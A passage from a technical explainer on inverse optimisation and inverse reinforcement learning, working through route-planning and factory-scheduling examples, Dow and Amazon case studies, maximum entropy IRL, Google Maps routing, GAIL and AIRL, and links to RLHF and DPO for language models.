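For the dispatcher, the loss on day 1 is 6 − 2*w* kilometres when *w* is below 3 and zero otherwise. On day 2 it is zero for *w* up to 10 and *w* − 10 beyond that. A simple measure of distance between plans is the number of mornings on which the formula picks the wrong route. This count is 1 for every *w* below 3, then drops to 0. If a program starts at *w* = 0 and tries slightly larger values, the count stays the same but the suboptimality loss falls immediately, so the program can use the loss to work out whether to raise or lower *w*.

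According to Chan and colleagues, distance has such jumps for most forward problems, and minimising it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Whole-number decisions make it harder. Dixit and colleagues explain that the plans the weights would produce also become unknowns, and each must satisfy all the constraints of its own forward problem. Every past plan in the data therefore adds another full scheduling problem. The suboptimality loss needs no predicted plans, only inequalities that are linear in the weights.

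Under certain conditions, minimising distance leads to the best possible weights as the data grow. The suboptimality loss is more convenient but has no such guarantee. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, a later paper by Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, bounds the suboptimality loss without assuming that the person's choices were optimal. But the bound concerns how well the weights explain the choices, and weights can explain choices well without being the person's own.

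The two measures can also disagree about which weights are best. Suppose the dispatcher's log includes the later morning from the consistency test, when the dispatcher took 41 km with 3 hard stops over 45 km with 1. That choice needs *w* to be at most 2, while day 1 needs at least 3. The total suboptimality loss is smallest, at 2 km, for any *w* from 2 to 3. At 2.5, the formula picks the wrong route on both mornings, by 1 km each time. Minimizing the number of wrong routes would instead favour a value such as 5, which gets one of the two right. So minimizing the suboptimality loss favours two near misses over one larger one, which makes more sense for estimating costs than for reproducing plans.

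Simulated planners show how big the difference can be. In a shift-assignment test in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the planner's schedules were within 0.11% of optimal on average under the recovered weights, but the decisions those weights produced differed from the planner's by 5.54%. In another test, the planner maximised total return but never made more than five products at a facility. When the fitted model omitted that rule, all three weights were exactly 1.00. With nearly equal weights, no plan looks much worse than any other, so the loss stays small even if the weights explain little about the planner's choices.

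### Finding rival plans as they are needed

A factory may have more feasible plans than a computer could store, and each one adds an inequality. Most of these inequalities don't matter, because only strong alternatives to the recorded plan can show that a set of weights is wrong. In 2009, Lizhi Wang proposed a cutting-plane method for inverse problems with whole-number decisions. It collects these strong alternatives by switching back and forth between two smaller problems.

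The master problem looks for the best weights given the rivals found so far. In the version that Dixit and colleagues used, it minimises

The recovered weights *c* minimize Σᵢ εᵢ + λ Σₖ |*c*ₖ|, subject to *c* · *x*ᵢ − *c* · *x̃* ≤ εᵢ for every known rival *x̃* to plan *i*.

The nonnegative number εᵢ is a provisional suboptimality loss, the amount by which the cost of plan *i* exceeds that of its lowest-cost known alternative. The λ term is a small penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to push unnecessary ones to zero. The master problem is linear, so it is easy to solve.

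In the cut-generating problem, the program uses the weights from the master problem to solve the forward problem for each set of past circumstances. If it finds a plan cheaper than the recorded one by more than εᵢ, it adds that plan to the list of rivals. The new rival's inequality rules out weights that had looked good only because that rival was missing, and the program then solves the master problem again.

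The procedure stops when no past plan has a new rival of this kind. It must eventually stop because only the corner points of the feasible region matter, and there are finitely many. This could still take a long time, so Dixit and colleagues also stopped it when the weights or the total loss had barely changed over several rounds, or after 20 rounds. In early rounds, any better plan can serve as a rival, so the program can cut short its search for the best one. It needs exact solutions only at the end, to establish that no better plan exists.

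This example applies the method to the dispatcher's first two mornings, leaving out the λ part. With no rivals yet, the master problem might start with *w* = 0, which makes route A better on both mornings. That matches the record on day 2, but on day 1 A beats the recorded route B by 6 km. A therefore becomes a rival and adds the condition ε₁ ≥ 6 − 2*w*. Every *w* from 3 upwards now gives a total loss of zero, so the master problem might return 12. At 12, route B beats the recorded route A on day 2 by 2 km, which adds ε₂ ≥ *w* − 10. The next value lies between 3 and 10, where neither morning has a better route than the recorded one, so the search ends.

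### The planners at Dow

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to a Dow plant that makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. A series of batches of one product is a campaign, and one round through the products is a cycle. The planner decides how long each campaign lasts. Longer campaigns build up stock of one product while customers use up the stock of the other seven.

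The researchers had 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. They treated the several planners who had made them as a single decision-maker. The plans show what the planners intended rather than what the plant did, because planners revise their plans regularly and carry out only the first few periods of each. The researchers fitted weights to 50 plans, tested them on the other 20, and repeated this with five random splits.

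After interviewing a planner, the researchers wrote the objective as a weighted sum of seven terms. One was the cost of holding inventory, and four were penalties for stock below or above its desired range at the start or end of a campaign. The other two penalised cycles of unusual length and gaps in production. They rescaled the terms beforehand so that the sizes of the weights would be comparable.

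The researchers compared three models by how far the predicted stock levels were from those in the planners' own plans. The simplest, which a company would probably start with, included only the holding cost, the one item with a known price. A five-term model added the stock penalties, and a seven-term model added cycle lengths and gaps. The error on the test plans fell with each addition. In the plan the researchers examined in detail, the one-term model's solution had much less stock than the planners' did, as we would expect from an objective in which stock is only an expense.

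In the seven-term model, the weight on holding cost was zero. This surprised the researchers, but a planner confirmed that they never calculate holding costs and manage stock by keeping it within the desired ranges. Two of the other terms already penalise excess stock, and the penalty on the size of the weights discourages using a third term for the same purpose, so the zero doesn't mean that planners think stock is free.

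The researchers turned their results into eleven hypotheses and put them to an expert planner.

| Hypothesis | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|
| Holding costs don't directly inform plans | True |
| Too little stock is worse than too much | True: planners don't want to miss sales when demand is high |
| Stock at the end of a campaign matters more than at the start | False: both matter, and the start more if anything |
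| Consistent cycle lengths are important | True: they keep stock down but leave a margin for uncertain demand |
| Planners strongly want to avoid downtime | True |
| Planners carefully balance avoiding gaps against keeping stock in range | False: idling the plant is very rarely worth considering |
| Early periods get more attention than late ones | True: most later demand is only a forecast |
| Avoiding low stock matters more in early periods | True |
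| Consistent cycle lengths matter more in late periods | True |
| Stock at the start of a campaign matters more than at the end | True |
| Some products get more attention than others | True |

Nine out of eleven is a good result, though anyone who has worked in a factory might have guessed several of the nine. The judgement also came from a single planner, after the researchers had explained their interpretation. The two rejections suggest that the planner wasn't simply agreeing.

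A weight can also mislead. The weight on production gaps was about the same as the one on cycle lengths and smaller than the weights on low stock, which suggests that planners would accept a gap when it helped with inventory. The planner said that they normally don't. But the past plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, possibly caused by something outside the model. Under a heavy gap penalty, each of those plans would score much worse than a similar plan without the gap, and the suboptimality loss adds up those differences. So a few unexplained gaps probably lowered the weight fitted to all 50 plans. As in the roadworks problem, a circumstance missing from the model can look like a preference.

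The mistake about the start and end of campaigns disappeared when the researchers let the weights change over time. Predictions had become worse towards the end of the 200 periods, and the planner explained that it makes little sense to perfect a part of the plan that will be redone anyway. The researchers then divided the horizon into four blocks of 50 periods, each with its own weights. The weight on low stock at the start of a campaign was high in the early blocks and then declined, while the weight on cycle length rose. Low stock at the start now counted for more than low stock at the end, as the planner had said it should. The earlier error probably occurred because a single set of weights had to fit both periods the planners cared about and periods they had barely thought about.

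In a final model, the weights also differed between products. This model predicted stock levels better than the others, but its weights are harder to interpret. A heavy penalty for running short of one product might mean that its customers have priority, or equally that its forecasts are always too low and planners have learned to compensate. The planner agreed that some products matter more, but nobody checked whether those were the products with large weights.

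The extra detail also takes computing time. Fitting took about 800 seconds with five terms, 3,000 with seven, 10,000 with time-dependent weights and nearly 60,000, or more than 16 hours, with weights for each product as well. A company would have to do this only occasionally, since making a new plan only requires solving the forward problem with the existing weights. I find it more striking that 50 plans were enough. This was largely because the constraints already specified that a tank has a maximum level and that the plant makes one product at a time, so the program didn't have to learn these facts from the plans.

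### Counting which stop follows which

The Dow planners could at least name the things they cared about. Canoy and colleagues, whose observations of route planners appeared at the beginning, wanted a method for delivery routes that needs no such list. They count how often a vehicle went directly from stop *i* to stop *j* in past plans. If *f*ᵢⱼ is that count, the estimated probability of going to *j* next is

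P(*i* → *j*) = (*f*ᵢⱼ + *s*) / Σₖ (*f*ᵢₖ + *s*),

where *s* is a small number, 1 in their tests, that keeps moves nobody has made before from having a probability of zero. The model is a Markov chain whose state is just the current stop.

The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its links. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the researchers give each link a weight of −log P(*i* → *j*), and the plan with the lowest total weight is the most probable one. Suppose vehicles leaving stop 4 went to stop 9 on eight days out of ten and to stop 2 on the other two. Without the small correction, the link to stop 9 has a weight of 0.22 and the link to stop 2 has a weight of 1.61. Existing routing software can use these weights in place of distances and still respect the vehicles' capacity.

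The researchers tested this on 201 daily plans collected from a company over nine months. The plans covered 73 different stops, of which 14 appeared almost every day and 30 in ten plans or fewer. For each new day, the program learned from earlier plans for the same day of the week. All versions came closer to the planners' routes than minimising distance did.

The most accurate version gave recent plans much more weight than old ones. The researchers set each plan to count 30% as much as the one after it, so the latest plan supplied about 70% of the evidence. When the number of stops suddenly dropped partway through the record, this version recovered after one plan, while the others took two or three. Planners work in a similar way, often starting from an old plan. But because the program relies so heavily on last week's plan, we can't learn much from it about why the planner made that plan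 as they did.

Routes based only on these probabilities were also longer than the planners' own, so the researchers mixed in probabilities that favour short links. With 80% of the weight on the record and 20% on distance, the routes were about as long in total as the planners', and the predictions remained accurate. The researchers also tried making the next stop depend on the previous two stops. This slightly improved the assignment of stops to vehicles, but solving a single day took over 2,000 seconds instead of less than one.

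Canoy and colleagues compared their counting method, on small simulated networks, with a form of inverse optimisation that learns a cost for every link. The inverse optimisation method reproduced the order of the stops slightly better, but its advantage shrank as the networks grew. The counting method was much faster, and with more training data its routes also had lower costs by the simulated expert's standard.

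### The Amazon challenge

Most research of this kind uses simulated routes or one company's private records. In 2021 Amazon and MIT released a large public collection of routes and held a competition with $175,000 in prizes. The competition drew 2,285 participants, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, which describes the winning entry. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round.

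The training data consist of 6,112 routes from Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Amazon's drivers drove them in July and August 2018, according to *On the Power of Delayed Flexibility* (2023). Amazon graded 2,718 of the routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. Contestants had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 further routes, and the score measured how far each prediction was from what the driver did:

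score = sequence deviation × (travel-time edit distance / number of edits).

Sequence deviation compares the order of the stops. The fraction is roughly the average travel time per edit needed to turn one route into the other, so swapping two neighbouring stops adds little to the score. Identical routes score zero.

The score measures only how closely a proposed route resembles the driver's. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the challenge ignored the total cost of a route, which is one of the industry's main concerns. In its example, a driver's route took 177 minutes of travel and a similar planned route took 174.5. A contestant who proposed the shorter route would have lost points. That penalty makes sense if the driver knew something the travel-time estimates left out, and the grades give some reason to think the best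 drivers did. But the contestant would have lost the same points if the driver had simply wasted two and a half minutes.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues applied inverse optimisation to the challenge after the competition had ended. Amazon had altered the stops' coordinates to protect customers' privacy, so the researchers learned costs between zones, the areas Amazon uses for planning. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting another, and about 85% of the time the next stop is in the same zone as the previous one.

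The program gives each link between zones a weight, initially the straight-line distance. It takes one past route, computes the order of zones with the lowest total weight, and compares this with the driver's order. It then lowers the weights of links that only the driver used, raises the weights of links that only the computed route used, and moves on to the next route. These updates come from a variant of the suboptimality loss that subtracts an amount from a rival route's total for every link where it differs from the driver's. The driver's total therefore has to be lower by a margin, so setting every weight to zero no longer gives a perfect fit.

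With learned costs alone, the method scored 0.0535 and would have come 11th among the 48 finalists. A version tailored to the challenge scored 0.0302, enough for second place. The main addition was fixed penalties based on the zone codes, which look like "G-12.3B". Drivers tend to finish all the zones with related codes before moving on, and to follow the codes in sequence. The researchers also changed the learning algorithm, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement. Still, each penalty was much larger than a typical starting cost, so a pattern that people had spotted in the data probably contributed more than the fitted costs did.

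It is also unclear whether the pattern comes from the drivers or from Amazon. Amazon made the zone codes for its own planning, and its software gives drivers a suggested route. If that route follows the codes, drivers who follow it will appear to prefer consecutive codes, and the method will learn the same costs as if they actually did. The method also put about 32% of zones in the wrong position, despite finishing second. Its score stayed low because the misplaced zones were usually close to the right ones.

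Several contestants used inverse reinforcement learning, treating the route as a series of separate decisions. They did poorly, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues think this was because, with a few dozen stops, there are too many combinations of places already visited for a program to work out the value of each.

### Training a program to resemble old routes

A neural network can build a route stop by stop without calculating the value of every situation. In 2025, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, trained one with the reward

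reward = −(1 − β) × distance − β × arc difference,

where the arc difference is the average number of links in the new route that are missing from the past ones. (This β sets the balance between the two parts and has nothing to do with the β in the softmax choice model.) The network generates pairs of routes, and the program labels the one with the higher reward as preferred. Training then makes preferred routes more probable, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of each route's probability in place of its value. The word "preference" can mislead here, because no person compares any routes. The labels come from the formula.

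The past routes were also artificial. The researchers drew sets of 20 customers from the 73 in a standard test problem, multiplied each distance by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate a driver's preferences, and computed a good route. They made 29 randomly altered copies of it. On these data, 12.5% of the links in the network's routes differed from the past routes, compared with 55.3% for the Markov model of Canoy and colleagues and 36.9% for an earlier neural network that predicts transition probabilities.

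Another result from the same test makes that win less decisive. A network trained only to keep routes short differed on 28.6% of links, beating both earlier methods for learning preferences. The simulated driver's costs were never more than 20% away from the true distances, so a short route was already a good guess. The company data of Canoy and colleagues showed that real planners can be much further from the shortest route, and the ranking might be different for them. The new network did better than the Markov model on unfamiliar test problems, differing on 26.5% of links compared with 71.6%. This is unsurprising, because the Markov model relies on a table of counts, which has no information about stops it doesn't contain.

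The best results came with β set to 1, which removes distance from the reward, so the network is rewarded only for resembling old routes. Although the method uses reinforcement learning, it is closer to behavioural cloning than to inferring an objective, because the researchers chose the reward themselves.

### A weight or a frequency

A weight on hard stops still applies after the city builds its loading bays. Like any copied policy, a table of transition frequencies keeps to the old order of stops until the planner changes it by hand. A version that favours recent plans will catch up within a week or two, but only by copying the planner's changes.

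The zone costs of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues are somewhere in between. We can compare them with distances. The costs that the algorithm changed moved by 28.6% on average, and an increase suggests that drivers find a link less attractive than its length implies. But each pair of zones has its own number, and the method doesn't explain any of them. For a zone that no driver in the training data visited, the method uses straight-line distance. The network of Pan and colleagues is even harder to inspect, because what it has learned is spread over all its parameters.

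Frequencies have one advantage: nobody has to guess the planner's goals in advance. If the researchers at Dow had forgotten about cycle lengths, the other six weights would have had to absorb the effect, and the results might have looked just as convincing. But the planner at Dow could tell that the weight on production gaps was too low because planners think about production gaps. A probability of 0.8 for driving from stop 4 to stop 9 would be much harder to dispute, since it might reflect a good parking space, a customer's opening hours or just the planner's habit.

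## Recovering a reward from sequences of actions

A driver who usually goes from stop 4 to stop 9 may not value stop 9 itself, but may go there because it is a good place to be before the school traffic starts. Inverse optimisation avoids this problem by evaluating a finished plan as a whole. Inverse reinforcement learning models the plan one action at a time, so it has to infer what the driver expected each action to lead to.

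### Looking past the next step

Suppose a driver leaves a depot for a single customer. The ring road goes straight there in 6 km. Another road reaches a square after 2 km, where the driver has to choose between two streets. From the square, the front street takes another 2 km but ends where parking is hard, while the back street takes another 5 km and has easy parking.

Taking the ring road makes sense once we count the whole trip. On the first leg alone, it looks 4 km worse, and a driver who takes it would seem to enjoy driving. Under the dispatcher's formula, the trip through the square comes to 4 + *w* by the front street or 7 by the back street, so a driver who always picks the best route takes the ring road whenever *w* is at least 2.

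The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does this calculation for any Markov decision process:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′), where *V*(*s*) is the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value *V* of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. To test a candidate reward, a program usually has to solve this equation for the whole network, and it may have to test thousands of candidates.

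### Margins and feature counts

Ng and Russell's method from 2000 takes as given a policy assumed to be optimal, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. In every state, the expert's action must have a value at least as high as any other action's. Because the policy is fixed, these conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, so linear programming can find rewards that satisfy them.

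A reward of zero everywhere fits the expert's actions here too, so Ng and Russell needed rules for choosing among reward functions. As The Gradient explains, they preferred rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the alternatives, and they penalised the total size of the rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. Their method returns a single reward function, chosen partly for its simplicity.

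In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues made the required margin larger for alternatives that differ more from what the expert did. But any margin method needs the expert's behaviour to earn clearly more reward than the alternatives. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features always leave out something the expert cared about (summarized in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If our driver takes the ring road on five mornings out of ten, the back street on three and the front street on two, no route is clearly the best.

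Abbeel and Ng had offered a way round part of this in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the expected total reward of a policy is the same weighted sum of its expected feature counts:

μ(π) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) under the policy π.

The driver's feature counts over the ten mornings are 5.9 km and 0.2 hard stops per trip. Any policy with the same counts earns the same total as the driver under every set of weights, including the driver's own, so a program can do as well as the driver by matching these counts, without knowing the weights.

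Abbeel and Ng's program starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to a collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is nearly zero. The program then outputs the collected policies, some mixture of which nearly matches the expert's counts.

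The weights it used along the way may differ from the expert's, and the mixture can behave quite differently from the expert. If hard stops were the only feature, a program that took the back street on eight mornings and the front street on two would match our driver perfectly on that feature, even though the driver's favourite route was the ring road.

### A probability for every reward

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, allows for noise from the start. Its inputs are the demonstrations, a model of the transitions and a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before any behaviour is observed. The method assumes that the expert picks each action with a softmax probability based on that action's *Q*. The program then draws many rewards at random, with those that explain the behaviour better coming up more often. The output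 is a distribution over rewards, which shows how uncertain the answer still is. Ng and Russell's method is a special case that picks the single most probable reward under a prior favouring zeros.

Drawing the samples is slow because each one requires solving the planning problem again. The model is also slightly inconsistent, because it allows the driver to make a mistake at the depot but computes *Q* as if the driver will make none at the square.

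This affects the predictions when routes branch. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. The Bayesian model gives each road out of the depot a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a road get a quarter each. Rawat and Rust call this a bias, and the method described next gives each route a third. But if the two routes differ only in which side of a block the van passes, giving each route a third repeats the red-bus mistake, and the Bayesian answer is better.

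### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature counts match. Many policies satisfy it, so they chose the most random one to avoid adding patterns that the data don't support. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

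Entropy measures randomness. It is the average of −log *p* over the possible outcomes, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Caution is also a reason to maximise it. Gleave and Toyer point out that if an adversary could pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, choosing the one with maximum entropy would minimise the expected prediction error (measured as log loss).

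The problem is to find the policy π that

maximises the expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to μ(π) = the observed feature counts.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier θₖ to each feature's constraint. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, and the solution has the form

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = θ · *f*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

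*V*(*s*) = log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)).

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in how it computes *V*, which is a little more than the value of the best action. The gap between the two values is larger when there are several good actions. The third line is the softmax choice model applied to *Q*. It has no β because scaling the weights has the same effect as changing β.

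The policy in these equations is also the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, among all policies of this softmax form. The program can therefore find the weights by climbing the likelihood, whose gradient is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts under the current policy.

If the driver makes fewer hard stops than the model predicts, the program lowers the weight on hard stops. It keeps adjusting the weight until the two counts agree.

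### One update by hand

We can run this on the driver's ten mornings. As before, β is 0.5 per kilometre, so each kilometre has a reward of −0.5. We keep that fixed, use no discounting, and learn only θ, the reward for a hard stop, starting from θ = 0.

The program first works backwards from the customer. At the square, the front street has *Q* = −1 and the back street has *Q* = −2.5, so

*V*(square) = log(exp(−1) + exp(−2.5)) = −0.80.

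At the depot, the road to the square has *Q* = −1 − 0.80 = −1.80, and the ring road has *Q* = −3. The softmax formula then gives a probability of 0.77 for heading to the square and 0.82 for taking the front street from there.

Next the program works forwards to calculate the expected number of hard stops per trip under this policy, which is 0.77 × 0.82 = 0.63. The driver averaged 0.2, so the gradient is 0.2 − 0.63 = −0.43. With a step size of 1, θ moves from 0 to −0.43, which is equivalent to a *w* of about 0.9 km.

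| Route | Length | Hard stops | Driver's mornings | Predicted at θ = 0 | After one update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 6 km | 0 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Square, then front street | 4 km | 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Square, then back street | 7 km | 0 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Further updates bring θ to −1.91, so a hard stop counts as much as about 3.8 km of driving. The model's route frequencies match the driver's exactly only because we invented the ten mornings to suit the model. The method guarantees only that the feature counts match.

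### Why "causal"

Ziebart's first version, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole trips. This works when each action has only one possible result. When results are uncertain, the entropy of a trip includes randomness the driver can't control, such as whether a level crossing is closed. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa et al., 2018) describes this as a bonus that draws the policy towards unpredictable states. With our numbers, a road with a fifty-fifty crossing would get a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, which is worth as much as saving 1.4 km.

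Causal entropy, introduced in 2010, counts only the randomness of each action given what the driver knows at that moment. Using it removes the bonus, and the model no longer depends on the driver knowing the future.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the principle to large populations in which each member responds to the group's overall behavior. The basic maximum entropy method needs the transition probabilities and a complete list of states, and it has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for every update to the reward.

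### The same equations in economics

Economists had already derived these equations in the 1980s for dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, developed the standard version by extending McFadden's random utility theory to sequences of decisions.

In Rust's model, the driver doesn't randomise. Each action's reward includes a disturbance ε that the driver can see and the observer can't, such as a delivery lorry blocking the front street. If the disturbances are independent Gumbel variables, redrawn at each decision, McFadden's argument gives the softmax formula again, with *Q* as the value, and *V* satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

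The entropy term in this model is the average hidden reward, ε, of the action the driver takes. When the driver takes an action that has probability π, its ε averages −log π. In the example at θ = 0, the front street has probability 0.82, so its hidden reward averages 0.20 when the driver takes it. The back street has probability 0.18, and its average is higher, at 1.70, because the driver goes the long way round only with a good reason. Adding these averages to the visible values gives −1 + 0.20 and −2.5 + 1.70, which both equal −0.80, the value of the square.

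In machine learning, the entropy term is usually a preference for mixing actions, built into the objective. Rawat and Rust find it hard to see why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. The two readings fit the data equally well, but they have different implications for software that uses the result. Software that always takes the route with the highest visible reward loses little or nothing that matters if the driver's variation came from a taste for mixing or simple carelessness. But if the driver was responding to blocked streets, the same software ignores that information and will sometimes do worse than the driver did.

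The economists also use the inferred reward differently, mostly to predict how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish households want from cars when taxes on new cars were very high, then simulated lower taxes. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions.

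Econometricians also use a shortcut based on the softmax formula, in which the log of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the choices' *Q*'s. In 1993, Hotz and Miller used this to estimate part of the solution from how often people chose each action, so the program no longer had to solve the planning problem for every candidate reward. This adds noise when some choices are rare. A 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt also removes the need to model the transitions, by learning from recorded transitions instead.

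### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

In an early test in 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a maximum entropy model to some of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers had chosen, then used it to predict the others. Rawat and Rust report that it predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly. That figure probably measures how much of each driver's route the prediction matched, because a far larger system at Google later matched only about half of its routes completely.

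Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) describe that system in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Its road network has 200 million states, one for each road segment. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million later ones, all from the same two-week period.

Learning a reward was more practical here than learning a policy, which would have to specify which way to turn at every junction for every possible destination. A reward needs only one number for each move between road segments, whatever the destination, so Google can compute these numbers in advance and use ordinary route-finding software to find the routes.

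The researchers compared their method with a system that minimises predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the traveller's exactly. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 16%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, which they tested only in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of 24%. The often-quoted 16 to 24% is therefore about 7 to 11 more exact matches per hundred trips.

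The new algorithm accounted for little of the improvement. In the nine test areas, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of driving routes, and maximum entropy with a linear reward matched 45.2%. With the largest reward model, maximum entropy matched 50.1% and the new algorithm matched 50.3%. That model has 360 million parameters, most of which are separate adjustments for individual road segments.

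Some of those adjustments have nothing to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the error and produced better routes. If someone corrected the map but left the bonus in place, the model would overvalue the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the system inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what its users want.

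The trips came from people using the app's navigation. As with Amazon's zone codes, the model may therefore also have learned partly from the routes an earlier system suggested.

The new algorithm uses the soft Bellman equation for a limited number of steps and assumes the best route after that. With a limit of ten steps, it gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than standard maximum entropy. The researchers guess that drivers weigh all the options nearby and use a rough estimate for the rest of the trip. The differences in accuracy are small, though, so this is weak evidence about how people plan.

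### A critic in place of a formula

A robot's joints can take endless combinations of positions, so a program can't list the robot's states the way it can list road segments. In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel replaced the hand-made features with a neural network and the exact solution with sampled behaviour. Adversarial methods also removed the need for a model of the transitions between states.

They also address a weakness of behavioural cloning in long tasks. A cloned driver who makes one wrong turn ends up on a street that isn't in the training data and is then more likely to make another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard result that if the copy errs with probability ε on situations like those in the data, its expected number of errors over *T* steps can grow in proportion to *T*²ε. Training on the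 situations that the copy itself gets into can reduce this to *T*ε, if the expert is available to label them. For a 1% error rate over 50 turns, *T*²ε is 25 and *T*ε is 0.5.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, lets the program practise without asking the expert again. Its input is the demonstrations plus an environment or simulator to act in. A second network, the discriminator *D*, sees pairs of states and actions and estimates the probability that each came from the expert. The two networks play a game:

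the policy minimises, and *D* maximises, E[log *D*] over expert behaviour + E[log(1 − *D*)] over the policy's behaviour,

with an added entropy bonus for the policy. The program updates *D* to tell the two apart better, then uses reinforcement learning to make the policy harder to tell from the expert, and repeats. If the game reaches its end point, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert does.

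The output is a policy rather than a reward. When the policy matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator gives every pair a probability of one half, so its scores no longer rank any action above another. Earlier scores also depend on where actions led during training, so they can be wrong when the environment changes.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to get a reusable reward from the same game. It builds the discriminator from two parts:

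*f*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*), with *D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a* | *s*)).

The function *g* is meant to learn the reward for the action itself, and *h* is meant to learn how good it is to be in a state. In our example, *h* should learn how good the square is as a place to continue from, so that *g* reflects only the 2 km drive to get there. After training, the program keeps *g* and discards the rest.

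Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They trained it on demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. The policy from GAIL failed completely, but the ant learned a new way to crawl using the reward from AIRL. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the AIRL ant could practise with its damaged body while the GAIL policy had been learned for a healthy one. But a reward is useful because it allows this practice, whereas a fixed policy gives a program no goal to practise towards.

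The proof that *g* recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the reward depends only on the state. Otherwise *g* and *h* can partly substitute for each other, which is one form of a more general ambiguity in rewards. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, who pay or wait for the next chapter, Lee, Sudhir and Wang avoided this problem by setting the reward for quitting to zero and measuring everything else against it. They could do this because readers can always quit, but it works only if quitting is neutral.

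### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions, which were a problem in robotics, are therefore known exactly. But the reward is missing, because there is no formula for a good answer for most writing.

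In these terms, the usual fine-tuning on good examples is behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is inverse reinforcement learning in a broad sense, because it uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on that reward. Direct preference optimisation combines the two steps, leaving the reward implicit instead of computing it separately. It uses the relation that Hotz and Miller used, that differences in log-probability reveal differences in value, and adjusts the model's own probabilities until they agree with the comparisons.

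More recent work learns a reward from examples alone. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used one language model as both the policy and the critic in an adversarial game. The policy reasons and writes an answer, and the critic compares it with an expert's answer and either tries to identify the expert's or calls a tie. The gradient for the reward is the average over expert answers minus the average over the model's own answers, as in the driver's update.

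The researchers tried this with small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, and on poetry. For poetry, another model, GPT-5, judged how often the small model's poem beat one by an expert.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Learned critic | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
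| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
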